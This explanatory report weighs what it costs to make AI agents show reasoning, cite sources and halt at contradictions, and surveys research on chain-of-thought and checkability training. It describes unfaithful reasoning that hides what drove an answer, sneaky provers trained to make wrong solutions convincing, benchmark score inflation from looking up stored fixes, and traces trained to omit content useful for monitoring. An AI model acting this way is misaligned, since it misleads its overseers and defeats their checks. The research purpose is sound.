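# What it costs to make AI agents show their reasoning, cite evidence and stop at contradictions

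## The three requirements and the costs to be counted

An AI agent is a language model (a program that reads and writes text) that carries out a task over several steps, using tools such as search, code or email. A chatbot answers a question and leaves a person to decide what to do with the answer, while an agent also acts, for example by running a search, sending a message or placing an order. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes this process as a loop. On each pass, the agent takes in an observation, retrieves relevant stored information and proposes an action. A checking step examines the proposal, and then the agent carries it out, which changes what it observes on the next pass.

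An agent that takes a wrong step may already have spent money by the time anyone reads about it, while a wrong sentence in a chat has no effect until someone acts on it. People who deploy agents therefore try to make the work easier to check. They can require the agent to write out its reasoning, support its claims with sources, and stop when it finds a contradiction. With these requirements, the agent writes more and the user waits and reads more. The answer may also get worse, and work may stop for no good reason.

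### One order, handled four ways

Suppose an agent buys parts for a factory that needs 500 pump seals within 12 days, and it has to choose between two suppliers. Supplier A charges $4,000 and Supplier B charges $4,600. B delivers in 9 days, and the agent finds no reason in the files to doubt that. It finds two delivery times for A. The contract sets delivery at 14 days, but A's sales office wrote in an email that this order would take 10. Neither supplier accepts cancellations.

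With no requirement beyond finishing the job, the agent might report:

> Ordered 500 seals from Supplier A for $4,000.

That takes a few seconds to read, and it gives the user no hint that delivery was ever in question. Now require the agent to give its reasoning:

> Supplier A costs $600 less than Supplier B and delivers in 10 days, within your 12-day limit, so I ordered from Supplier A.

The user can see that the choice rests on the figure of 10 days and may object if they remember the contract, but will otherwise find the argument sound. Text like this is an explanation, meaning text that the agent offers in support of an answer, whether or not it records how the agent reached the answer. The agent may have chosen A because A came first in the price list, and written the argument about delivery afterwards. If so, the explanation lacks faithfulness, which is the degree to which written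 reasoning reflects what actually determined the answer.

With a requirement to cite evidence, the message might be:

> Supplier A charges $4,000 (price list, row 3) and delivers in 10 days (email from Supplier A, 4 March). Supplier B charges $4,600. I ordered from Supplier A.

Citation coverage is the share of claims in an answer that carry a citation. This message makes three claims about the suppliers and cites a source for two, so its coverage is two thirds. Citation correctness is the share of citations whose source supports the claim. Row 3 lists $4,000 and the email gives 10 days, so correctness is 100%. Neither measure accounts for evidence that the agent left out. Here the agent never mentioned the contract, so the seals may still arrive two days late.

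Finally, the agent may have to stop at the mismatch:

> I have not ordered yet. Supplier A's contract sets delivery at 14 days (clause 6), but its email of 4 March gives 10, and you need the seals in 12. Supplier B delivers in 9 days for $600 more. Should I order from B, or ask A to confirm the 10 days in writing?

This is a halt, in which the agent stops before the next consequential action and tells the user why, by refusing, asking or handing the task over. It is triggered by a contradiction, which is a pair of statements that cannot both be true or that the agent cannot both obey. The statements may come from instructions, documents, tool results or the agent's own text. Whether they contradict each other depends on their exact wording. If clause 6 had read "no later than 14 days", both figures could have been true, and the agent could reasonably have ordered from A. If the seals then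 arrived on day 10, stopping would have been a false halt, which is a halt on a task the agent could have finished correctly without help.

The halting message also contains reasons and cites a clause, so the requirements overlap. A developer who introduces all three at once and sees fewer late deliveries won't know which requirement caused the drop.

### Reasoning produced and reasoning shown

The agent that wrote the one-line report above may have reasoned at length first. Many current models write a reasoning trace, the intermediate text that precedes an answer, whether or not anyone wants to read it. Users may see the trace in full, as a summary or not at all.

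Developers cannot turn off the reasoning trace in Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject any request with reasoning turned off, and Google offers no way to disable it in Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three companies charge for the whole trace, though customers receive at most a summary. Anthropic uses a different model to write that summary.

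Little of the bill for a response comes from the text it displays. Companies price text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A sample usage record in OpenAI's *Reasoning models* lists 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning. At $50 per million output tokens, the September 2026 price in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that response would cost 5.9 cents, including 5.1 cents for reasoning that the user never sees. Adding a 100-word explanation (say 130 tokens) would cost about two thirds of a cent more. Reading the explanation at 240 words a minute would take 25 seconds. If the reader's time costs $40 an hour, that adds 28 cents, about forty times the price of the tokens.

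So where a model reasons anyway, showing the reasoning mainly adds reading time. It may also change the answer, since a model that has to phrase its steps for a reader may take different steps, and this effect is harder to predict. The accuracy a model loses when developers train it to make its answers easy to check is called the legibility tax. Showing the reasoning can also slightly lengthen the wait. Anthropic notes that leaving out the summary lets the answer start sooner, though it doesn't lower the bill.

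This accounting fails when a model is not already reasoning. Developers can still turn reasoning off in Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Luna, and even the Claude models that always have it available may skip it on an easy request. In these cases, an instruction to explain step by step makes the model write text it would not otherwise have written, so all the added tokens and time are due to the instruction. The instruction may also improve the answers, which displaying an existing trace cannot do.

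A user also can't always get the trace by asking. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that instructions to reproduce internal reasoning in the answer can trigger a refusal, after which an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, may take over the request. The factory's buyer can instead get a summary or an explanation that the agent writes when asked, but either may omit the factor that decided the choice.

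### Three ways to impose a requirement

The cheapest way to set these requirements is to write them into the prompt, the text that a developer or user gives the model along with the task. Google Cloud's *Instruct the model to explain its reasoning* supplies the wording "Think step by step and print out the thinking process". Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends telling the model to quote the relevant passages of long documents before it starts the task. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* tells the model to finish and answer once it has useful evidence and citations for its factual claims. Anthropic's sample prompt for Claude Fable 5 tells the model to pause only for destructive or irreversible actions, real changes of scope, and input that only the user can provide. An order that nobody can cancel is irreversible, so the purchasing agent should stop.

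Small differences in wording can reverse the agent's behaviour. *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* (Singh and Okcular, 2025) includes a sample prompt that instructs the model to respond to an ambiguous question with up to three clarifying questions or a set of labelled interpretations. Its sample rules for web research instruct the model to resolve contradictions and ask no clarifying questions, so the purchasing agent would have to choose between 10 and 14 days by itself. Even a well-worded prompt cannot force the model to comply.

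In training, the developer adjusts the model itself over many examples until the behaviour appears without anyone asking. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask for clarification where its predecessors would have assumed an answer, and conflicting guidance in a stored instruction file may make it pause. Customers have to work around these habits with prompts, and the guide provides some that make the model stop less often, because OpenAI does not offer fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own examples) for this model.

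A developer can also put a program around the model to check its output. In Xu's loop, this check comes between proposing an action and executing it. For the seals, the program could make the agent enter the delivery time from the contract in one field and the time from the email in another, and block the order if the numbers differ. The check runs on every order, including those where the model would have ignored an instruction. But it catches only the mismatches somebody anticipated, and it would also block the order if the agent had copied the 10 days from an email about a different part.

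Such a program can easily confirm that a quoted phrase occurs in the file the agent named, but deciding whether the phrase supports the claim takes a second model or a person. The program can also confirm that written reasoning exists, but little else, because no one can tell from the text alone whether it is faithful. Xu would match the strictness to the risk, letting lookups go ahead with minimal deliberation but requiring extra verification or a person's confirmation for payments and other irreversible operations.

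### What goes on each side of the scales

| | What to count |
| --- | --- |
| *Costs* | |
| Tokens and money | All the text the agent reads and writes, at its price, including retries |
| Waiting time | Time to the first readable word and time to the finished task |
| Accuracy | Answers that were right without the requirement and are wrong with it |
| Reading and checking time | Minutes the user spends on the reasons and the sources |
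| Satisfaction | Any drop in users' ratings of the agent or their willingness to use it |
| False halts | Stops on tasks the agent could have finished correctly without help |
| *Benefits* | |
| Fewer errors made | Answers that were wrong without the requirement and are right with it |
| More errors caught | Wrong answers that the user rejects or corrects before relying on them |
| Fewer irreversible mistakes | Wrong orders, payments or deletions that nobody can undo |

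Accuracy counts as both a cost and a benefit because a requirement can introduce errors in some answers while correcting others. A single accuracy figure shows only the net effect.

The monetary cost of agents is easy to underestimate. Xu lists retries and context growth among their hidden costs. Context grows when text from earlier steps goes back into the model at later steps, and the customer pays for it again as input. Suppose an agent writes a 200-token explanation at each of 20 steps. Writing these 4,000 tokens costs 20 cents at the GPT-6 Astra price. If every later step includes all the earlier explanations, the model also reads 38,000 tokens, which adds 38 cents at $10 per million, nearly twice the cost of writing the explanations. OpenAI's discount for stored text reduces the 38 cents to about 8.

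Satisfaction and error-catching need separate measurements. The buyer may like the explanation of why Supplier A won, rate the agent highly for it, and approve an order that arrives late. This is overreliance, which means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. Another user may resent the question about clause 6 but avoid a late delivery because of it. Someone who saw only the ratings would wrongly conclude that the agent had helped the first user more.

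### The same agent without the requirement

Each of these quantities is a difference, so measuring it requires a comparison with the same agent on the same tasks without the requirement. The definition of a false halt already includes this comparison, because "could have finished correctly" refers to what would have happened without the halt.

Suppose the purchasing agent handles 100 orders with no duty to halt, and gets 92 right and 8 wrong. Given the same orders and a duty to halt, it halts on 12 and completes 88, of which 85 are right. Its accuracy on completed orders rises from 92% to about 97%. Judging the 12 halts requires the first run's results for the same orders. If the agent had got 5 of those orders wrong, halting prevented 5 errors. The other 7 were false halts, because they interrupted orders it had got right. Whether preventing the 5 errors justifies the 7 false halts depends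 on how much a late delivery costs compared with an interruption.

The comparison agent also has to match in every other respect. An agent with citations that runs on a newer model or a higher reasoning setting may do better for reasons unrelated to citing. Singh and Okcular recommend fixing the reasoning setting, measuring a baseline and changing one thing at a time when moving to a new model, and the same advice applies here. The agent without the requirement also has to be the agent as it comes, which today may already reason in private and ask questions unprompted. An instruction to halt will look nearly useless on a model whose developer has already trained it to stop.

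A language model's behavior also varies between runs. The agent might follow the contract in one run and the email in the next, so a single baseline run can mislabel a halt. Repeating the baseline gives a success rate for each order. If the agent chooses a supplier that delivers on time in nine out of ten baseline runs, a halt on that order has a 90% chance of being false.

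## Written reasoning: tokens, waiting time and effects on accuracy

Two formulas give the direct cost of making a model write more:

*added price = extra output tokens × price per token*

*added delay = extra output tokens ÷ generation speed*

Suppose an instruction to reason step by step adds 1,200 tokens, the developer charges $15 per million output tokens, and the model generates 80 tokens a second. The extra text costs 1.8 cents and takes 15 seconds. If the reasoning comes before the answer, the user waits an extra 15 seconds for the answer to begin. If the agent answers first and explains afterwards, the answer arrives as early as it would without the reasoning, but the model can't use the explanation to work out the answer.

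Fifteen seconds of somebody's time usually costs more than 1.8 cents. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, put both costs into one formula:

*full cost = price of all tokens + hourly wage × output tokens ÷ (3,600 × tokens per second)*

At the mean US wage of $33.54 an hour, the 15 seconds of waiting cost 14 cents, nearly eight times the price of the tokens. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra ran on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, waiting made up more than 80% of the full cost at every setting compared. The formula assumes that the user does nothing else in the meantime, so it overstates the cost of an agent that works overnight.

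### Agents that reread their own words

Reasoning that stays in an agent's history is billed again as input at every later step. If the agent writes *r* tokens of reasoning at each of *k* steps, the model processes the first step's reasoning *k* − 1 more times, the second step's *k* − 2 more times, and so on down to zero for the last step, which adds *r·k*(*k* − 1)/2 input tokens in total.

An agent that writes 500 tokens of reasoning at each of 40 steps, and rereads all its earlier reasoning each time, uses 20,000 output tokens and 390,000 input tokens. With input at $3 per million tokens and output at $15, the rereading costs $1.17 and the writing 30 cents. Doubling the number of steps doubles the writing but roughly quadruples the rereading, to 1.58 million tokens. These figures leave out caching, the discount for stored text. If stored text costs a tenth of the normal price, and the model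 reads each new piece once at full price, the rereading costs about 17 cents instead of $1.17.

The formula counts only text that stays in the history. Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026) point out in *The Reasoning Tax* that a hidden trace adds cost and delay to the step that produces it but does not necessarily lengthen the input to later steps. An explanation in the agent's visible messages usually does lengthen that input.

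Agents take in far more tokens than they produce. In tests on manufacturing data, *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents* (2026) recorded 75,608 input tokens per task for Anthropic's Haiku, against 1,583 output tokens, because each turn sent the growing history again. In *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), reasoning made up 29% to 41% of the output for one Qwen model and 46% to 68% for one Gemma model, with tool calls taking up much of the rest. On tests that consist of single questions, by contrast, the reasoning trace accounted for a median of 94.7% of the cost across the reasoning runs that Wani and colleagues analysed. To reduce costs, developers should therefore look at the length of the trace for single questions, but first at the number of steps for agents.

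Some reasoning can lower the total cost of a task by reducing the number of model calls. Many models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every setting, Sun and colleagues found that it needed an average of 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort. Turning reasoning off made these tasks 4.58 times as expensive. On software repairs that GPT-5.6-sol completed at every setting, however, going from low to the highest effort tested raised the number of calls from 14.7 to 28.4 and the cost from $0.27 to $1.24. Input charges accounted for $0.43 of that increase.

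### Where reasoning raises accuracy

Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a model to reason in writing before it answers. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collects 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers of results with and without it. Accuracy rose by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words or finding shortest paths, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with written reasoning and 56.1% without it.

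Their own experiments, with 14 models, gave similar results. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as much as 95% of the gain from written reasoning came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output. They also separated planning a solution from carrying it out, and found that reasoning mainly helped with carrying it out. A model that wrote a formal plan and passed it to a solver program did better still. So an agent that can run code often has a better option than long written arithmetic.

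Newer models are harder to test because many reason unprompted. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, gave models the same questions under three conditions: they asked for step-by-step reasoning, asked for the final answer alone, or began the answer themselves and cut the model off after at most 16 tokens. On competition mathematics, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, with its reasoning mode off, scored 2.7 points higher with the step-by-step prompt than when asked for the answer alone, and 16.0 points higher than with the forced short answer.

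The gap arises because Qwen4-Max often wrote more than the answer when asked for the answer alone. It did so on 79% of the questions, and every such reply that the researchers sampled contained a step of reasoning. Reasoning raised the model's score by 16 points, but the *instruction* to reason raised it by less than 3, because the model was mostly reasoning already. The smaller number is the better estimate of what a developer would gain by adding "think step by step" to a prompt. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, the median gain across models was only 0.7 points.

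Built-in reasoning modes show a similar split between tasks. Wani and colleagues compared models with reasoning on and off, and divided the points gained by the multiple of tokens used. A model that gains five points for five times the tokens scores 1, which they treat as breaking even. The average was above 1 for competition mathematics, programming and IFBench, a test of following several instructions at once. It was low for MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, two hard exams that they class as knowledge recall. They argue that writing down the steps of a proof or program helps because each step limits the next, but a model that never learned a fact can't recover it by thinking longer.

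The break-even point is only a convention, since five times the tokens is worth paying for if an error costs $1,000. IFBench also has just 58 questions, but its result matters for agents, which often have to satisfy several conditions at once. Reasoning may help the agent that buys pump seals meet its price, quantity and deadline, but the agent still has to read clause 6 of the contract to learn what it states.

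Professional exams fall in between. *ActuBench* (2026) compared six pairs of models on hard actuarial questions, with reasoning on and off. The average gain was about 3.5 points for about 2.5 times the cost, but results varied widely. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 85% to 98% at 4.7 times the cost, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost two points.

Extra reasoning tokens improve accuracy very little when the difficulty lies outside the reasoning. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested models on 85 visual puzzles. Raising GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to its highest setting, "xhigh", multiplied the cost almost a hundredfold and raised accuracy from 2.4% to 10.6%, or from about two puzzles to nine. The models were failing to pick out the right details in the image, and reasoning longer about the wrong ones didn't help. *ToolSearcher* (2026) found that reasoning modes didn't improve overall results when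 models had to select suitable tools from a large collection. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found no significant change from higher effort on two tests of inferring what other people believe.

Reasoning can also lower accuracy on tasks that a model already does well. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested operations on the individual characters of a text. With four worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 95.2% without reasoning and 88.6% with it. According to the paper, the reasoning trace introduces variation in format, and on a nearly solved task this hurts accuracy more than the reasoning helps.

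### Paying for the highest setting

Agents solve more tasks on average at higher effort settings, but exceptions are common enough to matter. When Sun and colleagues raised GPT-5.6-sol from high to xhigh on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89. They ran each task once per setting, and in a separate test with repeated runs, such reversals were about as frequent as chance would produce. The result is therefore weak evidence that the higher setting does harm, but good reason to doubt that it reliably helps.

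Cost rises with reasoning effort more predictably than accuracy does. On tasks that a model solved at every effort setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. In the manufacturing tests, giving Claude Sonnet a reasoning budget made it check more of its work on one task, which raised its tool calls from 17 to 24 but left its correctness unchanged.

Part of the gain from high effort may come from looking up answers rather than from better reasoning. In SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, the project's stored history can contain the correct fix. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-sol looked the fix up on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at xhigh. When they removed the history and restricted network access, its success rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. The original scores therefore overstate what reasoning adds, because part of what users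 pay for at high effort is a more persistent search for the existing fix.

Their proposed alternative is to start at the lowest effort and retry at the highest only if the result fails a check. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 88.6% of the time with this method, compared with 83.0% when it always used its top setting, and the cost was 17.4% lower. Some of that improvement presumably comes from having a second attempt. The method needs a reliable check before anything irreversible happens. Software often has tests that can do this, but the buyer of pump seals learns whether the delivery date was right only when the seals arrive.

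### When reasoning changes what the agent does

The comparisons so far are mostly about how reasoning affects accuracy, but reasoning can also change what an agent tells the user. Li, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Makes LLM Agents Introverted*, tested agents that help a customer over several turns, with 115 tasks in an online shop, 50 at an airline and 224 on a phone. One version of each agent had to call a "think" function before every reply or action, and the other did not.

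GPT-5's success rate fell from 75.2% to 73.2% on the shop tasks and from 50% to 42% on the airline tasks when it had to think first. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 58% to 20% on the airline tasks. There were only 50 airline tasks, so GPT-5's drop amounts to four tasks, while Gemini's amounts to 19 and is much harder to attribute to chance. DeepSeek-V3.1's success rate fell by 6.7 points on the shop tasks but rose by 3.8 on the airline tasks.

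Li and colleagues attribute the losses to agents telling customers less. A human annotator checked their automatic counts on 20 of DeepSeek-V3.1's conversations and found an average of 47.1 statements of information per conversation without the think function and 37.8 with it. In one shop task, an omission led to an error. A customer wanted to cancel a garden hose from a larger order, but the shop could cancel only whole orders. The agent without the think function mentioned this, and the customer kept the order. The agent with the function overlooked the restriction in its private reasoning, left it out of its reply and asked the customer to confirm the cancellation, which the customer did.

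This explanation probably doesn't cover every case. GPT-5 wrote about as many long replies with the function (3.04 per task) as without it (3.09), so shorter messages can't explain its losses. The effect also depends on how the developer imposes the thinking. When Li and colleagues had the agents write a thought in ordinary text before each action, five of the seven models did better on the airline tasks.

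The study also tested telling agents to disclose as much information as possible, which raised success by up to four points. But the agents given this instruction did not have to call the think function, so the result doesn't establish that the instruction offsets the harm from requiring it. All the models in the study are also older than the current generation. The instruction is still easy to test in any agent that reasons privately and then talks to a customer.

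Written reasoning can also change how agents use tools. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), models that reasoned before deciding whether to call a tool made fewer needless calls on easy tasks, but they also skipped calls that hard tasks needed, and the reasoning added tokens.

Asking a model for even one sentence of explanation can change its decision. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) asked 20 models to choose between two options, such as an 80% chance of winning 5,000 or a certain 3,500. Each model answered 324 questions ten times each. A third of the questions asked for the choice alone, a third for the choice with a one-sentence explanation, and a third for the choice with a brief mathematical explanation. The researchers compared the answers with those of a hypothetical agent that always picks the higher average payoff. In the example, that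 agent would take the gamble, which is worth 4,000 on average.

Leading models trained in mathematical reasoning behaved much like that agent, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. More than half of the reasoning models chose almost the same way whether or not they had to explain. Conversational models had correlations below 0.5, and their choices changed more easily. Writing a one-sentence explanation usually brought their choices closer to the higher payoff, but writing a mathematical one often pushed them away again. Both kinds of explanation moved Claude Haiku 4.5's choices away from the higher payoff.

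The prompts asked for the letter A or B "plus" an explanation. A model writes from left to right, so wherever it gave the letter first, the request for an explanation must have influenced the choice, not the explanation itself. Ge and colleagues did not test the two orders separately, and all 324 questions come from three basic pairs of gambles, so their results don't show how large the shift would be in other decisions, such as purchasing. Still, the shift means that a developer who adds explanations to an existing agent purely to keep a record should test its decisions again.

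### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

Written reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer, though readers naturally assume it does. A model performs a long numerical computation before it produces each word, and nothing forces the words to describe that computation. The answer may be settled before the reasoning starts, or depend on something the reasoning never mentions. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) cites earlier experiments that found both. In some, models followed a misleading hint without mentioning it. In others, models gave the same answer after researchers cut or corrupted the reasoning, or their internal activity revealed the answer before the first word of reasoning.

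Despite results like these, the content of written reasoning may still affect a model's decisions, and *Why2Speak* tests how much. In its experiment, an assistant follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. It should speak at only about 13% of these points. Mendi and Bent used Qwen3-8B, a small open model that can run with or without reasoning. They had it reason and decide, then altered the reasoning and had it decide again.

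Cutting the reasoning off halfway changed 27.7% of the decisions, and replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Much of the change came from breaking the usual format, which makes this model behave more as it does without reasoning, when it speaks almost all the time. The 27.7% therefore can't be attributed to the content of the reasoning alone. The difference between the two figures is a better measure of the content's effect. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning preserved 12.6 percentage points more of the original decisions than filler did, so the content had a real but modest influence.

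Mendi and Bent also trained simple classifiers to predict the model's decision from its internal activity, to find out when the model reached it. They scored the classifiers on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Before the reasoning began, the classifiers scored 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 that a classifier achieved from the text of the conversation alone. They stayed near that level for the first three quarters of the reasoning and reached 0.976 at its end. In this setting, the model seems to have reached its decision late in the reasoning, which is some evidence against the idea that it was merely justifying a decision it had already reached.

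Rewarding the model for decisions that depended on its reasoning did not strengthen that dependence. The difference was 12.6 points in the original model and 6.3 to 11.0 points in three training runs with the reward. Mendi and Bent suspect that the reward measured the wrong thing, since a model can come to depend on having *some* text in the reasoning slot without depending on its content.

Reasoning also made Qwen3-8B interrupt less but miss more useful openings, so whether it helped depends on which error matters more. Without reasoning, the model interrupted at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent and missed 2.6% of the useful openings. With reasoning, those rates were 23.2% and 57.9%. On a score from 0 to 1 that gives speaking and silence equal weight, reasoning raised its score from 0.096 to 0.536. A version that Mendi and Bent trained to decide directly reached 0.620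 but left no reasoning to inspect. Asking GPT-5.1 to reason lowered its score from 0.436 to 0.288.

These results all come from synthetic conversations, and the tests of tampering and internal activity cover only one small model. The 12.6 points are therefore not an estimate of how much a current commercial model depends on its trace. The filler test can still be used on other models, and an evaluator who only deletes reasoning and counts changed answers will overstate how much the content mattered. A wrong figure in a trace is worth following up because the content can affect the decision, but a trace without mistakes is weaker evidence because the deciding factor may be missing from it.

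### Why users often get a summary

Most customers of the large developers never see the full trace, partly because it is long. The 1,200 tokens in the first example come to roughly 920 words, which take nearly four minutes to read at 240 words a minute. If the reader's time costs $40 an hour, reading the trace costs about $2.56, while generating it costs 1.8 cents. A 100-word summary takes about a ninth of the time to read.

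Developers also have a commercial reason to hide the trace. A rival can collect thousands of questions with a strong model's traces and answers, and train a cheaper model to imitate them. DeepSeek used output from its own model R1 to train smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families in this way. Final answers alone teach an imitator less about how to reach them. When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it listed competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding the trace.

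OpenAI also wanted to keep the option of monitoring the trace for signs of misbehaviour, which works best if the model writes freely. A developer that published every trace would want to train the model to keep its traces polite and presentable, and that training might also teach the model to leave out the parts most useful for monitoring.

Customers pay for reasoning text they cannot inspect. Sun and colleagues compare it to what economists call a credence good, where the buyer can't tell even afterwards how much was necessary. They argue that providers should make the charges verifiable. A summary can also omit part of the trace, such as the sentence in which the purchasing agent noticed the 14-day clause and went ahead anyway.

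## Training models to give checkable answers, and the accuracy it can cost

A correct solution can still be almost impossible to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school word problems, rewarding it only for correct final answers and not for solutions that others could follow. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. The researchers then rewarded solutions that a much weaker model could check, hoping that people would find them easier to check too.

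### The prover-verifier game

Their method adapts a game that Cem Anil and three co-authors proposed in 2021. It has two players, a strong model that writes solutions (the prover) and a weak model that scores them (the verifier). The weak model had about a thousandth of the strong one's training compute. Each round has four steps:

1. The prover writes solutions to problems with known answers, some right and some wrong.
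2. The researchers train the verifier to score right solutions above wrong ones.
3. They train the prover in two roles. In the helpful role it earns reward for right solutions that the verifier scores highly, and in the sneaky role for *wrong* solutions that the verifier scores highly.
4. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and start again.

A trick stops working once the verifier has trained on it, so the sneaky prover has to find subtler errors. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives an example based on a word problem. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. A sneaky solution from the third round restates the problem correctly, but then multiplies Aliya's age by five instead of three to get Shawna's age, and arrives at 75 for the father.

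In the version that worked best, the reward depends on *V′*, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem:

- *V′* if the solution scores above average and its answer suits the role
- −*V′* if it scores above average and its answer does not suit the role
- −1 if it scores average or below

A helpful prover that writes a wrong solution therefore loses more the more convincing it is.

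The game is designed to achieve two properties. Write π(*x*) for the prover's solution to problem *x*. Let *c*(*x*, *z*) be 1 if solution *z* ends in the right answer and 0 otherwise. Let *v*(*x*, *z*) be 1 if the verifier accepts *z* and 0 otherwise.

*Completeness* means that the helpful prover always solves the problem and the verifier always accepts its solution. Formally, *c*(*x*, π(*x*)) = 1 and *v*(*x*, π(*x*)) = 1 for every *x*.

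*Soundness* means that for every prover π′ in the same model family and every *x*, if *c*(*x*, π′(*x*)) = 0 then *v*(*x*, π′(*x*)) = 0. The verifier rejects every wrong answer from such a prover.

Both ideas come from interactive proofs in computer science, where a weak verifier questions a powerful prover before accepting a claim. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) stresses that soundness must hold against every prover, while researchers measure a model's success at convincing the verifier as an average over problems. A verifier that rejects 99% of ordinary wrong solutions is still unsound if a prover can learn to write the 1% it accepts.

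No neural network meets these definitions exactly, so Kirchner and colleagues tested approximate soundness by training new sneaky provers to attack the finished verifiers. The attacks generally needed more training to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. The results also depended on the verifier's size relative to the prover's. Training became unstable and produced garbled solutions when the verifier was a tenth of its usual size, while a verifier as large as the prover led to solutions that were accurate but hard to follow.

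### What the game cost in accuracy

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a difference Kirchner and colleagues called a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness. According to OpenAI, the game kept half of the improvement from training for correctness alone, which implies that the model started at about 40%.

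Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, had already counted such a loss as a tax and suggested measuring it by the extra computing needed to recover the lost performance. A model with 60% accuracy would reach 84% with twice the computing if its attempts were independent and a perfect checker picked the better of two. But the attempts were far from independent. On around a third of the problems in each round, the 128 sampled solutions were either all right or all wrong. Retrying can't help with a problem the model always gets wrong, so recovering the 20 points would take more computing than this calculation suggests.

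To measure how much easier solutions became to check in return for the lost accuracy, the researchers gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution, without a calculator or scratch paper, and collected 15,983 judgements. People made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the model trained only for correctness as on less optimised ones. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where checking matters most. By the end of the game, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as those of the starting model.

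The evidence that sneaky solutions also became harder for people to spot is weaker. It comes from a pilot with ten checkers who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

Whether easier checking makes up for 20 points of accuracy depends on how many wrong answers get through. Suppose people misjudge 30% of the hard-to-read solutions and 15% of the checkable ones, right and wrong alike. Out of 100 answers:

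| | Trained for correctness only | Trained to be checkable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers | 80 | 60 |
| Right answers accepted | 56 | 51 |
| Wrong answers | 20 | 40 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 6 | 6 |

With these numbers, checkers miss half as large a share of the errors, but the model makes twice as many, so the user accepts just as many wrong answers and gets fewer right ones. Checkability training would help the user only if it reduced accuracy less or improved checking more.

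### Solving first, explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suspected their measurement was too pessimistic. Their prover had to find the answer and justify it in the same text, so the pressure to be readable may have limited its problem-solving. They proposed letting one model reason without having to be readable and training a second to turn the result into a clear proof.

Kim and Lee built this design. They first trained a solver purely for correctness and then froze it. A second model, the translator, receives the problem and the solver's solution, which it rewrites in checkable form. In its honest role, the translator must keep the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, it must argue for a wrong one. Kim and Lee give the sneaky translator the right answer so that it can avoid that answer without having to solve the problem.

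They also changed the definition of completeness. It now requires the verifier to accept a translation whenever the translation's answer is right (if *c* = 1, then *v* = 1). A system that gets 57% of problems right can fully meet this condition, whereas a single unsolved problem would violate the earlier definition.

For each problem and role, the translator writes four versions. The verifier scores them, and *v′* is a version's score after rescaling the four scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

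| Translator's version | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Honest role, but the answer differs from the solver's | −2 |
| Sneaky role, but the answer is right | −2 |
| Answer suits the role, score average or below | −2 |
| Sneaky role, wrong answer, score above average | *v′* |
| Honest role, solver's answer kept and right, score above average | *v′* |
| Honest role, solver's answer kept but wrong, score above average | −*v′* |

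The last row is a weak safeguard against persuasive proofs of wrong answers. With four versions, *v′* can't exceed about 1.7, so the translator is always penalized less for a convincing proof of the solver's wrong answer than for an unconvincing one, which carries a penalty of 2. The system therefore relies on the verifier to reject the solver's mistakes.

Kim and Lee tested the design on 1,024 grade-school problems. The untrained model solved 9.6%, the trained solver 57.0%, and the solver with its translator 56.9%. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. Their version of the ordinary prover-verifier game reached 22.3%.

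### Whether the translations are easier to check

The translator's prompt contains the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it, so the near-perfect accuracy mainly shows that the translator can copy an answer while training changes the text around it. A translator could score just as well even if its proof were useless.

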